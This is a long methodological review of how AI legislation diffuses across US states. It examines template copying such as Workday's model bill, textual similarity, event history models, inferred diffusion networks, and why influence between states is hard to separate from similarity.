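An earlier press report, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, drew on a confidential draft of the company's model bill. The news site found language closely resembling the draft's central elements in bills introduced in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington in January and February 2024. Pham and colleagues confirmed five of the six and added one from Oklahoma. Connecticut's bill, SB 2, fell below their threshold.

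Connecticut has some of the clearest evidence of contact between a company and a lawmaker. The bill's sponsor, James Maroney, told The Record that Workday executives had sent him their model bill and that he had considered its ideas. His bill also contained the model bill's most disputed line, which limited the rules to tools made or modified to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision. Critics said that an employer could escape the law simply by denying that its software was the controlling factor.

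A rule that counts sentences gives this line no more weight than any other, so a bill can copy the most important part of a template and still not be counted as similar. Two other things may have lowered Connecticut's count. Maroney was still revising the bill in March 2024, and the final version may have kept less of Workday's wording. Pham and colleagues also trimmed the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around their AI keywords, which left 23 per cent of the text on average, so long bills had fewer sentences with which to reach the threshold of ten.

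However, Illinois and Rhode Island also have matching bills, and Illinois has the most, although Workday said that it had not lobbied on AI governance in either state. Legislators there may have taken the text from colleagues in other states. Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the Washington bill, said that he had worked with Workday and other technology companies and had spoken to a Californian legislator whose bill Workday supported. A Workday executive also presented the company's ideas to a working group of legislators from several states, which Maroney ran. Workday's wording could have reached Illinois by any of these routes.

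The results may depend on the threshold. Pham and colleagues plotted how many sentences each bill shared with each model, but they give counts by year and state only for the cut-off of ten. A lower cut-off might have restored Connecticut to the results, but it might also have added bills that share only stock phrases. Ten sentences are also a smaller part of a long model than of a short one. They would be 5 per cent of a model with 200 sentences, but 25 per cent of one with 40. The Lawyers' Committee model is the longer one here, which may help explain why it has the most matches.

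These numbers are so small that a few sentences more or fewer could change a trend. Workday matches fell from five bills to one, and the 2025 figure covers only three and a half months. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed to the fall. That is possible, but a drop of four bills is weak evidence for any particular cause.

### Repetition within states

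A search for templates says nothing about bills that resemble each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a dissertation from August 2025, Kim examined similarity among more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found four patterns:

- legislators reintroduced a bill in the same state in a later session;
- near-duplicate bills appeared in one state during a single session, which Kim regards as symbolic;
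- bills in different states used similar rhetoric;
- text from one state reappeared in another state in a later session, but only to a limited extent.

Only the last of these looks much like one state following another, and Kim describes it as "cautious or selective diffusion". Kim attributes most of the similarity to legislative routine and to politicians signalling that they care about AI. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper on a collection of the same size and period, reports that copying across states is rare and consists mostly of definitions, while repetition within states is common.

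A sponsor who introduces the same failed bill three times adds three to a count of similar bills but has decided to borrow only once. Some of the three Illinois matches with Workday's model, or the two in California, could be repeats of this kind.

Shared definitions are weak evidence that one state read another's bill, because any drafter can take a definition of AI from federal law or from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. But a definition often decides who has to obey a law, as Workday's "controlling factor" line did. So copying could be rare and mostly limited to definitions, and still have large effects on what the bills would do.

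### Colorado's law and "policy contagion"

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by software that helps decide matters such as who gets a job. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, a 2026 commentary from a free-market think tank that opposes such laws, presents Colorado's law as the leading example of bad ideas spreading from state to state. It offers thin evidence, saying that several other states "have pushed Colorado's model" and naming Texas and South Carolina, but comparing no texts. MLex, a legal news service, reported in 2025 that at least 20 other states had proposed bills modelled after Colorado's. Many stalled, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill that the legislature had passed.

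Kim's results don't refute this. Twenty bills would be about 3 per cent of a collection of 600, so copying could be rare among AI bills overall but common among those on algorithmic discrimination. Legislators could also have followed Colorado's design in their own words.

Texas is a doubtful example, at least if R Street means the law that Texas enacted. DarrowEverett's *Patchwork AI Hiring Laws Create Rising Compliance Risks for Employers* says that law limits liability to intentional discrimination. Colorado's governor, by contrast, complained that his state's law would impose "significant, affirmative reporting requirements" on developers and on the businesses that use their systems. A Texas legislator may well have proposed a bill closer to Colorado's law, but then R Street's claim is about a bill that Texas did not pass in that form.

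A bigger difficulty is that Colorado was not the first state to consider this vocabulary. Its law applies where AI is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". Workday's template already had a sentence with the words "consequential decision", and versions of that sentence were in at least six states' bills before Colorado acted. If a 2025 bill regulates consequential decisions, its sponsor may have taken the idea from Colorado or from the same drafts that were available to Colorado's legislators.

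Comparing the text of bills could separate these possibilities better than R Street's list of states does. Researchers could look for passages in Colorado's enacted law that appear in no earlier bill or template. One candidate is "substantial factor", which Colorado used where Workday had "controlling factor", provided that no other state used it first. Unusual exemptions, unusual deadlines or mistaken cross-references would be stronger evidence. If several such features appear together in another state's bill, and only in versions written after May 2024, copying from Colorado becomes by far the most likely explanation. Researchers would also need to use the bills of early 2024 as a baseline. If the bills of 2025 are no closer to Colorado's text than those were, the wording gives no sign that the law's enactment changed what other states wrote.

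On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a bill that repealed and re-enacted the state's AI law in revised form, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. The revision provides another way to test whether other states were following Colorado. States that were should be more likely to adopt the revised wording than states that merely shared Colorado's original concern. But Colorado may itself have followed another state. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) likened the new duty to notify workers to one in a Connecticut bill that was then awaiting the governor's signature.

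### Documents that name their sources

Bills almost never cite the texts they draw on, but official guidance often does. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, used this to study what 35 states and Puerto Rico tell schools about AI. They counted the runs of five, eight and ten words that documents shared, and used sentence embeddings to find paraphrases and near-identical sentences.

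They found 6,239 shared ten-word runs. Because the runs overlap, a copied sentence of 30 words contains 21 of them, so about 300 such sentences would produce the whole total. At the strictest embedding threshold, a similarity of 0.98, they found 88 shared sentences.

Some of the overlap comes from a common source, the model guidance for schools offered by TeachAI, an initiative that the education non-profit Code.org helped to launch. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues say that their comparison of word sequences does not imply any direction of influence.

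They used citations to tell which state had borrowed from which, since a citation points from the borrower to the source. They found 61 cases of one state citing another and read each passage to see what the citation was for. In 53 cases the document only listed the other state's work as a reference or resource. In the other eight it acknowledged taking something specific, as when Wisconsin presented material as "borrowed from" Washington. Eight is a minimum, since a state can borrow without saying so, but these cases are much better evidence of influence than a similarity score.

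The citations also suggest that being early is not enough to be followed. Oregon, North Carolina and Washington published early and are among the most cited. California published in September 2023, before two of those three, and only four states cite it. Nor did geography matter much: states in the same region were no more likely to rely on the same sources than states far apart. (One of the researchers had helped to write Washington's guidance, which the paper discloses.)

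Das and Guha (2026) had no such citations in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They compared public registers, in which governments list the AI systems they use, by checking which of 23 kinds of information each register has a field for. Jaccard similarity, the number of fields two registers share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged 0.53 across 120 pairs.

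Every register had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, but almost any such list would, so those shared fields are not evidence of borrowing. Das and Guha therefore tested whether registers adopted within two years of each other were more alike than those adopted further apart, as they should be if governments were converging on a current model. They were only slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.540 against 0.504. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers shuffled the adoption years among the registers many times and recalculated it. About 18 per cent of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large (*p* = 0.184), so the result is no evidence of convergence over time.

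It isn't strong evidence against borrowing either, because the comparison covered only 16 registers and a government can copy one that is five years old. Das and Guha write that identifying a diffusion mechanism would take evidence of relationships between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or an account of the officials' design decisions. Rare fields, such as the one on ways to appeal that only the United States register has, might help researchers decide where to look for this evidence.

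### Scores in the middle of the range

Embeddings could catch what word matching misses, including a state that follows Colorado but uses different wording. However, their scores are hard to interpret. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) inadvertently demonstrate this in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They wanted to measure how strongly a policy bears on goals such as safety, national security and competition. They cut 91 policies into overlapping passages of 200 words, compared the passages with written descriptions of 31 policy features, and kept each policy's best score for each feature.

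On a scale of 0 to 100, most scores fell between 40 and 65. Carvão and colleagues take this as a sign that AI policies pursue several goals at once, but they acknowledge that embedding models tend to squeeze similarity scores into a narrow range, which would produce mid-range scores whatever the policies contained. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, scored 50 on competition and 39 on industrial policy. The 20 policies chosen to exemplify safety regulation averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security, partly because the researchers' descriptions of both goals include cybersecurity.

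The ranking of scores is more informative than their size. For 73 of the 91 policies, the highest score was for the goal under which the researchers had already filed it. But a score of 55 doesn't mean that two texts are 55 per cent alike, and nobody can tell whether it is high or low without scores for laws on unrelated subjects to compare it with. Keeping only the best passage also favours long documents.

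The most serious problem for a claim like R Street's is that these scores measure whether a subject is present, not what the law does about it. Carvão and colleagues warn that their method does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. A bill that extended Colorado's duties to more employers and a bill that exempted employers from those duties could both score as very similar to Colorado's law.

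## The timing of adoptions: event history models and inferred networks

If one state's law makes other states more likely to pass their own, states should adopt sooner once the places they pay attention to have adopted. Researchers can test this using only the date each state acted and what else was true of it at the time. They don't need to read the laws, so the method can also detect when a state followed another but wrote its own text.

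### The hazard of adoption

An event history model estimates the chance that a state adopts a policy in a given year, if it has not done so already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. The states that could still adopt form the risk set. A state leaves this set when it adopts, so a state that adopts in the tenth year contributes nine years without an adoption and one year with an adoption to the data.

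Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, brought this method into research on state policy. Earlier studies had mostly asked either what kind of state adopts early or whether neighbours adopt one after another. Neighbours are often alike, so a study that looked at only one of these could easily credit it with the work of the other. An event history model puts both into one equation. A common version is the discrete-time logit:

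log(*h*<sub>it</sub> / (1 − *h*<sub>it</sub>)) = *a*<sub>t</sub> + *bX*<sub>it</sub> + *cN*<sub>it</sub>

Here *h*<sub>it</sub> is the hazard for state *i* in year *t*, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of adopting. The term *a*<sub>t</sub> lets those odds rise or fall over time. *X* stands for the state's own characteristics, such as income or party control, and *N* is the number of neighbours that have already adopted. Diffusion researchers are mainly interested in *c*, the coefficient on *N*.

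Suppose a state with no adopting neighbours has a 5 per cent chance of adopting each year. Its odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. If *c* is 0.5 and two neighbours adopt, the log odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.72 and brings them to 0.143. The yearly chance is then 0.143 / 1.143, or 12.5 per cent, and the chance of adopting within five years rises from 23 to 49 per cent.

If the coefficient measured influence, neighbours would account for (12.5 − 5) / 12.5, or 60 per cent, of the adoptions by states in this position. But the same figures can arise when no state influences another. Suppose a lobbying campaign starts in one region and raises the yearly chance of adoption there from 5 to 12.5 per cent. In the campaign's first year, two neighbours of each remaining state in the region happen to adopt. In the second year, the remaining states have two adopting neighbours and a 12.5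 per cent chance of adopting, while states outside the region have no adopting neighbours and a 5 per cent chance. The model will estimate *c* at 0.5, as it would if the states were copying each other.

The time term accounts for a shock that hits the whole country equally, but not one that hits only some states. Adding the campaign to *X* would solve the problem if somebody had recorded where it ran. Otherwise, researchers need another design, such as a natural experiment.

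### State lotteries

Berry and Berry studied the 48 contiguous states from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted a lottery, to 1986, by which time 27 states had one. Their main data set for calculating probabilities had 901 state-years, about 3 per cent of which contained an adoption. They used probit, a model similar to logit, and controlled for elections, income, state finances and the share of residents who belonged to fundamentalist churches.

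The coefficient on the number of neighbours with a lottery was 0.25, almost three times its standard error. Probit coefficients are hard to read directly, so Berry and Berry turned theirs into yearly chances for a state with average income and average church membership:

| Situation | No neighbours with a lottery | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year after an election, average finances | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.5% |
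| Election year, average finances | 1.3% | 4.2% | 11.0% | 23.4% |
| Election year, poor finances | 2.1% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 30.0% |

Berry and Berry concluded that neighbours matter more when a state already has reasons to act. The numbers fit that view, but the equation has no separate term for the interaction. The probit curve is nearly flat near zero, so anything that raises a state's starting chance of adopting will make its neighbours look more important. The coefficient for state finances was also not statistically significant, so the bottom row is less certain than the other two.

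The case for real influence is stronger here than in many later studies because states had a known reason to respond to their neighbors. They were losing ticket sales across their borders. Geography is a good measure of which states influence each other when the pressure comes from shoppers who can drive to another state.

The number of neighbouring states that have already adopted a law is a poor measure of influence for frontier AI laws. New York and Illinois don't border California, and no neighbour of either state had passed such a law when they acted. The usual neighbour term would therefore be zero for both states, and the model could not detect California's influence even if it fully explained both adoptions.

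### Pairs of states

Counting the neighbours that have already adopted a policy gives each of them the same weight. To find out which ones a state follows, researchers can make each observation a pair of states (a dyad) in a given year, one the possible leader and the other the possible follower. The outcome is 1 if the follower's policy moves toward the leader's that year, and 0 otherwise. The model can then include facts about the leader, the follower and how similar they are.

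In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) used this design to study how states changed their Children's Health Insurance Programs between 1998 and 2001. The federal programme lets states design much of their own coverage, and Linder and colleagues note that Volden coded six features of each state's version. States were more likely to move toward programmes that had succeeded than toward failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs, and it mattered more when legislatures made the changes than when administrative agencies did.

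This result is harder to explain by similarity between states than a neighbour coefficient is. If states simply acted like others of their kind, they should move toward the failing programmes of similar states as readily as toward the successful ones. A weaker alternative explanation is that states can arrive at good designs independently more easily than bad ones.

Dyadic models have their own bias, which Boehmke identified in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009). Their results can suggest that states are emulating each other when the states are only converging on the same policy. In an invented example, eight of ten rich states and two of ten poor ones already have a policy. Another group of states has yet to adopt it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so this year, whatever any other state does.

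A rich leader has the policy eight times in ten, so the follower moves toward it in 8 per cent of pairs. When the leader is poor, the figure is 2 per cent. In the model's results, states will appear four times as likely to copy rich states as poor ones, although no state has copied another. The difference arises because wealth made the rich leaders adopt early, and a follower can only move toward a state that already has the policy.

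Boehmke corrects this by keeping a pair in the data only when the follower has an opportunity to emulate the leader. For a policy that states either have or lack, this means dropping pairs in which the possible leader has not adopted it. In the example, the rate is then 10 per cent for rich and poor leaders alike, and the false effect disappears. Boehmke also used real data on state pain management policies to show that the correction can change a study's conclusions.

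The correction can stop early adopters from looking influential merely because they were early, but it leaves at least two problems. First, if 20 states have a policy and one more adopts it, that single decision appears in the data as 20 moves toward a leader. A model that treats them as independent evidence will greatly overstate the certainty of its results. Second, the correction can't distinguish a follower that copied from one that would have acted anyway.

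### Inferring who follows whom

Berry and Berry had to assume that borders mattered. With network inference, researchers can instead infer which places lead and which follow from the order in which they adopt many policies. In 2015 the political scientists Bruce Desmarais, Jeffrey Harden and Frederick Boehmke applied this method to American states, using adoption sequences from more than 100 policy domains. Their algorithm came from computer scientists, who had built it to trace how information spreads between websites.

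The algorithm assumes that each later adopter got the policy from one of the earlier ones, and that a short delay is more likely than a long one. It starts with no ties between states. It tries every possible tie, adds the one that makes the observed sequences most probable, and repeats with that tie in place. If Oregon has often adopted soon after California, a tie from California to Oregon explains many adoptions at once, so the algorithm adds it early. A tie that explains only what existing ties already explain adds little, so the algorithm leaves it out.

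This line of research suggests that California and New York tend to set off adoptions across the country, while Florida, Oregon, Texas and Massachusetts more often start regional ones (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025, *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*).

A tie means that one state has repeatedly adopted soon after another, in a way that the other ties don't explain as well. It doesn't mean that officials in the two states had any contact. Suppose state B always copies A after one year, while state C ignores B and always copies A after two. C will then always adopt one year after B. Because the algorithm gives more weight to short delays, it will draw a tie from B to C and none from A to C. The network will correctly show A as the leader, but it will show the policy reaching C through B instead of directly from A.

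Ties also average over policy subjects. A state may follow California on car emissions but ignore it on schools, and a single network would give the pair one tie or none. Linder and colleagues found that linked states share more bill text than unlinked states do, which is independent evidence and some reason to think the ties reflect something real.

### From geography to party

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) asked whether the pattern of diffusion had changed over seven decades. They collected 602 policies that states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from abortion to wills, and fitted a logit hazard model to each decade.

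For each state that had not yet adopted, they identified the third of other states most similar to it in some respect. They then asked whether earlier adopters were more common in that group than chance would produce. The answer is a score from −1 to +1. Suppose 16 states have adopted. If five of them are among the 15 states nearest to Ohio, the geographic score for Ohio is 0.01, because five is about what chance would give. If ten of them are, the score is 0.998. Since every kind of similarity uses the same scale, the coefficients are comparable:

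| Earlier adopters were similar in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of state government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The last row applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both chambers. In the 2010s the average yearly chance of adoption was about 5 per cent. From that level, raising the party-control score from 0 to 1 would lift the chance to about 9 per cent, and raising the location score by the same amount would lift it to a little over 7 per cent.

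DellaVigna and Kim summarise their results as a shift from proximity, the best predictor between 1950 and 2000, to party alignment, the best predictor since. In their table, however, proximity was not the strongest predictor in the 1980s, and its largest coefficient comes from the 2010s. Proximity therefore still predicts adoption, though party alignment now predicts it better.

When the Medicaid health insurance programme began in 1966, for example, a state's voting record did not predict how soon the state joined. After 2014, when the Affordable Care Act let states extend Medicaid to more adults, Democratic states joined quickly. Many Republican states stayed out, even though the federal government paid nearly all the cost and Republican states had more residents who stood to benefit.

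One explanation for the change is that voters in different states now disagree more along party lines and governments are responding to them. To test this, DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy views and the volume of migration between states. The recent coefficient for vote share fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the one for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. This makes pressure from within the parties a more likely explanation than demand from voters.

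They also looked at states where one party gained full control of government, which happened 118 times between 1990 and 2020. Over the next four years, the yearly chance of adopting the winning party's kind of policy rose by about 2 percentage points compared with the other party's kind. They found no such effect after the 141 changes between 1950 and 1989.

DellaVigna and Kim give a causal interpretation only to this last comparison, which concerns the effect of a party on its own state. A Democratic government in Illinois may pass the same law as one in California because both want it, or because the same lobbyist visited both. The hazard coefficients can't rule out either explanation. This is a problem for anyone who studies recent laws, because the strongest predictor of adoption is now also the easiest to explain without one state influencing another.

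Party control now helps predict the spread of both policies that economists have found effective and policies they have found ineffective. If states learned mainly from results, as Volden's study suggests they did on health insurance, party should matter much less for the effective ones.

### Predicting adoptions outside the sample

A model can fit past adoptions well and still fail on new ones. A stricter test is to fit it to adoptions up to a certain date and compare its forecasts with what states did next. Two useful checks are whether the states that adopted had received higher probabilities than those that didn't, and whether the forecasts get worse when the term for earlier adopters is left out. Counting correct forecasts is not enough, because in the lottery data, predicting "no adoption" for every state in every year would be right 97 per cent of the time.

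Berry and Berry's published probabilities come from a model fitted to the same adoptions, so they are not forecasts in this sense. But lotteries kept spreading after 1986, and 44 states had one by 2013. Mallinson and Jansa refitted a similar model year by year and found that the effect of neighbours remained statistically significant in every version after the first, although it shrank somewhat after 1988. The original finding held up well, given that it was based on only 27 adoptions.

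Many other findings are less stable. Mallinson and Jansa repeated the exercise on 83 policies that at least 42 states had eventually adopted. They began with the earliest adopters, added later ones year by year, and tracked how the estimates changed. With fewer than about 20 adoptions in the data, the coefficient for neighbours often changed a lot, and for some policies it switched between positive and negative. It became more stable as more states adopted.

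Statistical significance did not stabilise in the same way. The neighbour effect was significant at some stage for only 22 of the 83 policies. For tougher penalties on shoplifting, it was significant in one early version of the model but not in later ones. For protections for victims of sex crimes, it gained and lost significance even with 30 to 48 adopters in the data. With dozens of policies and many versions of each model, some of these significant results are probably due to chance.

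All 83 models used the same general predictors, so a model built for one policy might do better. But the problem also affects studies of a single policy. In 2018 Lee Hannah and Daniel Mallinson found that medical marijuana laws were spreading among ideologically similar states. When they updated the study in 2024 with more adoptions, they no longer found that pattern.

A plausible reason for such reversals is that states that act first often differ from those that act last, so a study of early adopters may be correct about them but wrong about later ones. Mallinson and Jansa report that, as peer reviewers, they sometimes see studies with only 8 to 12 adoptions.

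Testing on new policies matters even more for inferred networks than for ordinary models. The model infers a tie from California to Oregon because Oregon adopted many policies soon after California did, so the tie will naturally predict those same adoptions. A fair test infers the ties from older policies and checks whether they predict the adoption of newer ones. DellaVigna and Kim's results suggest that such forecasts will go out of date. They simulated the spread of a policy that starts in California. With coefficients from the 1990s, it spread through the West and to some similar states elsewhere, such as Florida. With coefficients from the 2010s, it spread mainly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

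These models can therefore forecast which kinds of states are likely to adopt, provided that the recent past is a good guide. They are much less reliable for estimating the size of a neighbour's effect early in a policy's spread, which is when people want to know it. Even an accurate forecast does not show that one state influenced another, because both may be responding to a common cause, just as people on both sides of a street put up umbrellas when it rains.

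### Which states legislate on AI

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is an event history study of AI laws. It used the National Conference of State Legislatures' list of 181 AI bills from between 2018 and August 2022. States had enacted 27 of them. The event was a state's first AI law, and the model included terms for earlier adoption by bordering states and by states with similar ideology.

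Neither term was statistically significant. States were less likely to adopt when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI when voters are worried about their jobs. States with larger economies and states under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt, but the evidence for both was weaker.

The estimate for bordering states is too imprecise to rule out that states influenced each other. The coefficient was 0.86 with a standard error of 0.94, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 2.7. That range covers everything from an adopting neighbour cutting the odds of adoption by more than half to multiplying them by almost 15. The model had 15 predictors and no more than 27 adoptions, too few to estimate so many effects precisely.

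The findings about the economy are also doubtful. Inflation is the same for every state in a given year, and the data cover only about six years, so anything else that made one of those years unusual would look like an effect of inflation. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short, and legislatures can't pass AI laws when they aren't in session, regardless of unemployment.

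Parinandi and colleagues also modelled the proposal of AI bills, which gave them more events to analyse. Adoption by bordering or ideologically similar states again had no clear effect, but a state that had already passed an AI law had about eight times the odds of proposing another bill. This agrees with the comparisons of bill text, which found much more repetition within states than between them.

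Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Brookings Institution. They give the period as January 2023 to October 2025 but elsewhere describe the bills as those of the 2025 session. The second description seems more accurate, since other researchers have counted well over a thousand state AI bills since 2023.

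The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to go with an outcome. A high number of AI bills went with either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high income and a Democratic governor. Republican electorates went with few bills, as did older populations combined with low income or a Republican governor.

None of the conditions measured what other states had already done, so the study can't detect diffusion. Its remark that diffusion is likely to remain uneven is a guess rather than a finding. The study does suggest what to expect if states are responding only to their own circumstances. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both of the combinations of conditions that went with high activity. The first three are the states that have enacted frontier AI laws.

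This complicates the claim that California led New York and Illinois, because a model that assumes no influence between states already puts those two among the most likely to act. Both that model and the view that Democratic states follow California make Maryland, New Jersey and Washington the obvious candidates to act next. If one of them passes a frontier law, its adoption will fit both explanations equally well.

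A similar problem arises with countries. In December 2018 the EU's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence asked member states to produce national AI strategies by the middle of 2019. A hazard model of when countries adopt such strategies, with a term for neighbours' adoptions, would probably find strong diffusion within Europe. Some of that apparent diffusion would come from governments answering the same request.

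### What counts as an adoption

The laws that Parinandi and colleagues counted include a Utah partnership between universities and companies, committees to promote AI in Alabama and Illinois, and Colorado's ban on discriminatory algorithms in insurance. We have little reason to expect these laws to share the same causes. Among individual legislators, Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for bills that protect consumers, while votes on economic development bills showed no clear party pattern. A model that combines the two kinds of bills will average a partisan process with a non-partisan one.

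Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, measured how mixed the category is. They used a language model to sort 3,124 state AI bills by what each would do, and people checked the results. About 62 per cent of the bills would regulate AI, one in four was purely procedural (it would only set up a task force, study or report), and most of the rest would promote the technology. Procedural measures may well make up a larger share of enacted laws than of bills, because a task force is usually easier to agree on than a new legal duty.

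Suppose a state creates an AI task force in 2019 and passes a strict safety law in 2026. A model of first AI laws records an adoption in 2019 and then removes the state from the risk set, so it misses the 2026 law, which is the one that another state might have influenced. When Parinandi and colleagues reran their model and allowed states to adopt more than once, the coefficient for bordering states changed from 0.86 to −0.20. Both figures are too imprecise for the change to mean much, but it shows how far an estimate can move when the definition of the event changes.

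Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a narrower event, such as the first law that puts a duty on AI developers, though this leaves fewer adoptions to analyze. They could then use the task force as a predictor, to find out whether states that study AI go on to regulate it.

### Too few frontier laws, and some better candidates

By July 2026 three states had enacted frontier AI laws. California was the first, so its adoption can't be used to study how states respond to an earlier adopter. In the ten months after California's governor signed SB 53, two of the 49 other states (about 4 per cent) enacted a similar law. Because the numbers are so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 14 per cent. That range includes both figures from the earlier example: 5 per cent for a state that nobody had influenced, and 12.5 per cent for a state with two influential neighbours.

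Dividing the time into months would add hundreds of observations but no adoptions, and precision depends mostly on the number of adoptions. There is also no baseline to compare the 4 per cent with, because no state had a frontier law before California, and AI was changing so quickly that the adoption rate in 2023 would be a poor guide to what 2026 would have looked like without SB 53.

With so few cases, the result depends on small technical choices. California and New York both enacted their laws in 2025. Berry and Berry counted only neighbours that had adopted in earlier years, so under their rule New York had no state to follow. DellaVigna and Kim's main model also counts adoptions in the same year, so under it New York could have followed California. A model that dated New York's adoption by its legislature's vote would put New York before California.

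It is also uncertain which states belong in the risk set. The usual models assume that every state will eventually adopt. For frontier AI laws that seems unlikely, since many states have no large AI developers and some governors oppose such rules. Cure models, which medical researchers developed to account for patients who will never relapse, estimate the share of states that will never adopt. But they work best once adoptions have levelled off, and it is too early to tell whether that has happened with these laws.

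Among the more common kinds of AI law, the best candidates for an event history study are laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. More than 20 states have passed each kind, which is above the level at which Mallinson and Jansa found that estimates begin to stabilize. Laws that create AI task forces and rules on how state agencies use AI are other possibilities. Many states passed their deepfake laws within two or three years, so a yearly model would have too many ties, or states that adopted in the same year. Researchers would do better to use the exact dates on which bills were introduced and passed.

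Researchers could also analyse many kinds of AI law together in a pooled model, which can give each policy its own baseline rate of adoption while estimating the effect of earlier adopters across all of them. If states with Democratic governments followed California on deepfakes, chatbots and government use of AI, even after the model allowed for their shared politics, it would be more plausible that they also followed it on frontier safety.

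That would still be an inference from other laws. Deepfake bills protect candidates and the victims of fake images, and they burden large AI developers very little. A frontier safety law puts duties on a handful of powerful companies, which can lobby against it in every state that considers one. States may readily copy deepfake bills from each other but think much harder before copying a frontier safety law.

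## Separating influence from similarity: placebo tests, natural experiments and randomised trials

Event history models can show that states tend to act soon after similar states do, but they can't show why. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with a parent's question: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might follow Joey because Joey's example inspired him. The two might also have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because a taste for thrills drew them both to roller coasters. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example matters.

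In every case, an observer sees only that Joey jumps and then Ian does. Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data can't separate influence from similarity in unmeasured traits unless researchers add strong assumptions. The proof applies to states and companies as well as friends.

### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Take California and New York, and suppose that each has hidden traits, such as how worried its legislators are about AI. The graph has these arrows:

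- from California's hidden traits to California's earlier law;
- from New York's hidden traits to New York's later law;
- from both states' hidden traits to the tie between them, meaning whether New York's legislators pay attention to California;
- from California's law to New York's law, if there is any influence.

The two laws would be correlated even without the last arrow. California's law is a clue to California's traits. Since similar states pay attention to each other, California's traits are a clue to New York's, and New York's traits affect whether it passes a law. Researchers who study only pairs of states with a tie can't avoid this, because choosing those pairs also selects for similar states.

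Suppose half of all states are worried about AI and half are not. A worried state introduces a frontier AI bill in 20 per cent of years and an unworried state in 4 per cent. Each state watches one other state of its own kind, but no state copies another. If the watched state introduced a bill last year, there is a five in six chance that both states are worried, so the watching state has a 17 per cent chance of introducing one this year. If the watched state did not, the chance is 11 per cent. Similarity alone produces this difference, though it looks like influence.

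Controlling for each state's past behaviour or measured traits doesn't generally solve the problem, and neither does adding a third state to the graph. Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers need to measure either the traits that affect the policy or the traits that determine who pays attention to whom. The second may sometimes be easier. For example, if legislators followed each other's AI bills only because they belonged to the same multistate working group, researchers would need only its membership list.

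Their paper also gives a reason for caution when explaining policies by a state's own characteristics. In one simulation, people had a fixed trait and mostly knew others who shared it. A coin flip decided each person's first choice, and people then repeatedly copied those they knew. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, yet it came to predict choices with statistical significance, and later in the same run it predicted the opposite choices.

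The Brookings study by Denford and colleagues found that certain combinations of party, age and income are associated with many AI bills. The pattern suggests that states respond to their own circumstances, but it could also arise if similar states copy each other.

### Why asymmetry doesn't settle it

In 2007 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who were studying whether obesity spreads among friends, proposed a way to tell influence from similarity. Suppose Pat names Lee as a friend, but Lee doesn't name Pat. If they were merely similar, each person's earlier weight should predict the other's later weight equally well. Christakis and Fowler argued that if Lee's earlier weight predicts Pat's later weight better than Pat's predicts Lee's, Lee is probably influencing Pat.

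Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, uses an example to explain why this fails. Pat names Lee as a friend because Lee is the only person Pat knows who has also had to give up running after an injury. Lee goes to a support group for injured runners and names Lou, who has exactly the same injury. Lee is the closest match among Pat's possible friends, but Lee's closest match is Lou. The coefficients can therefore differ even when nobody influences anyone else.

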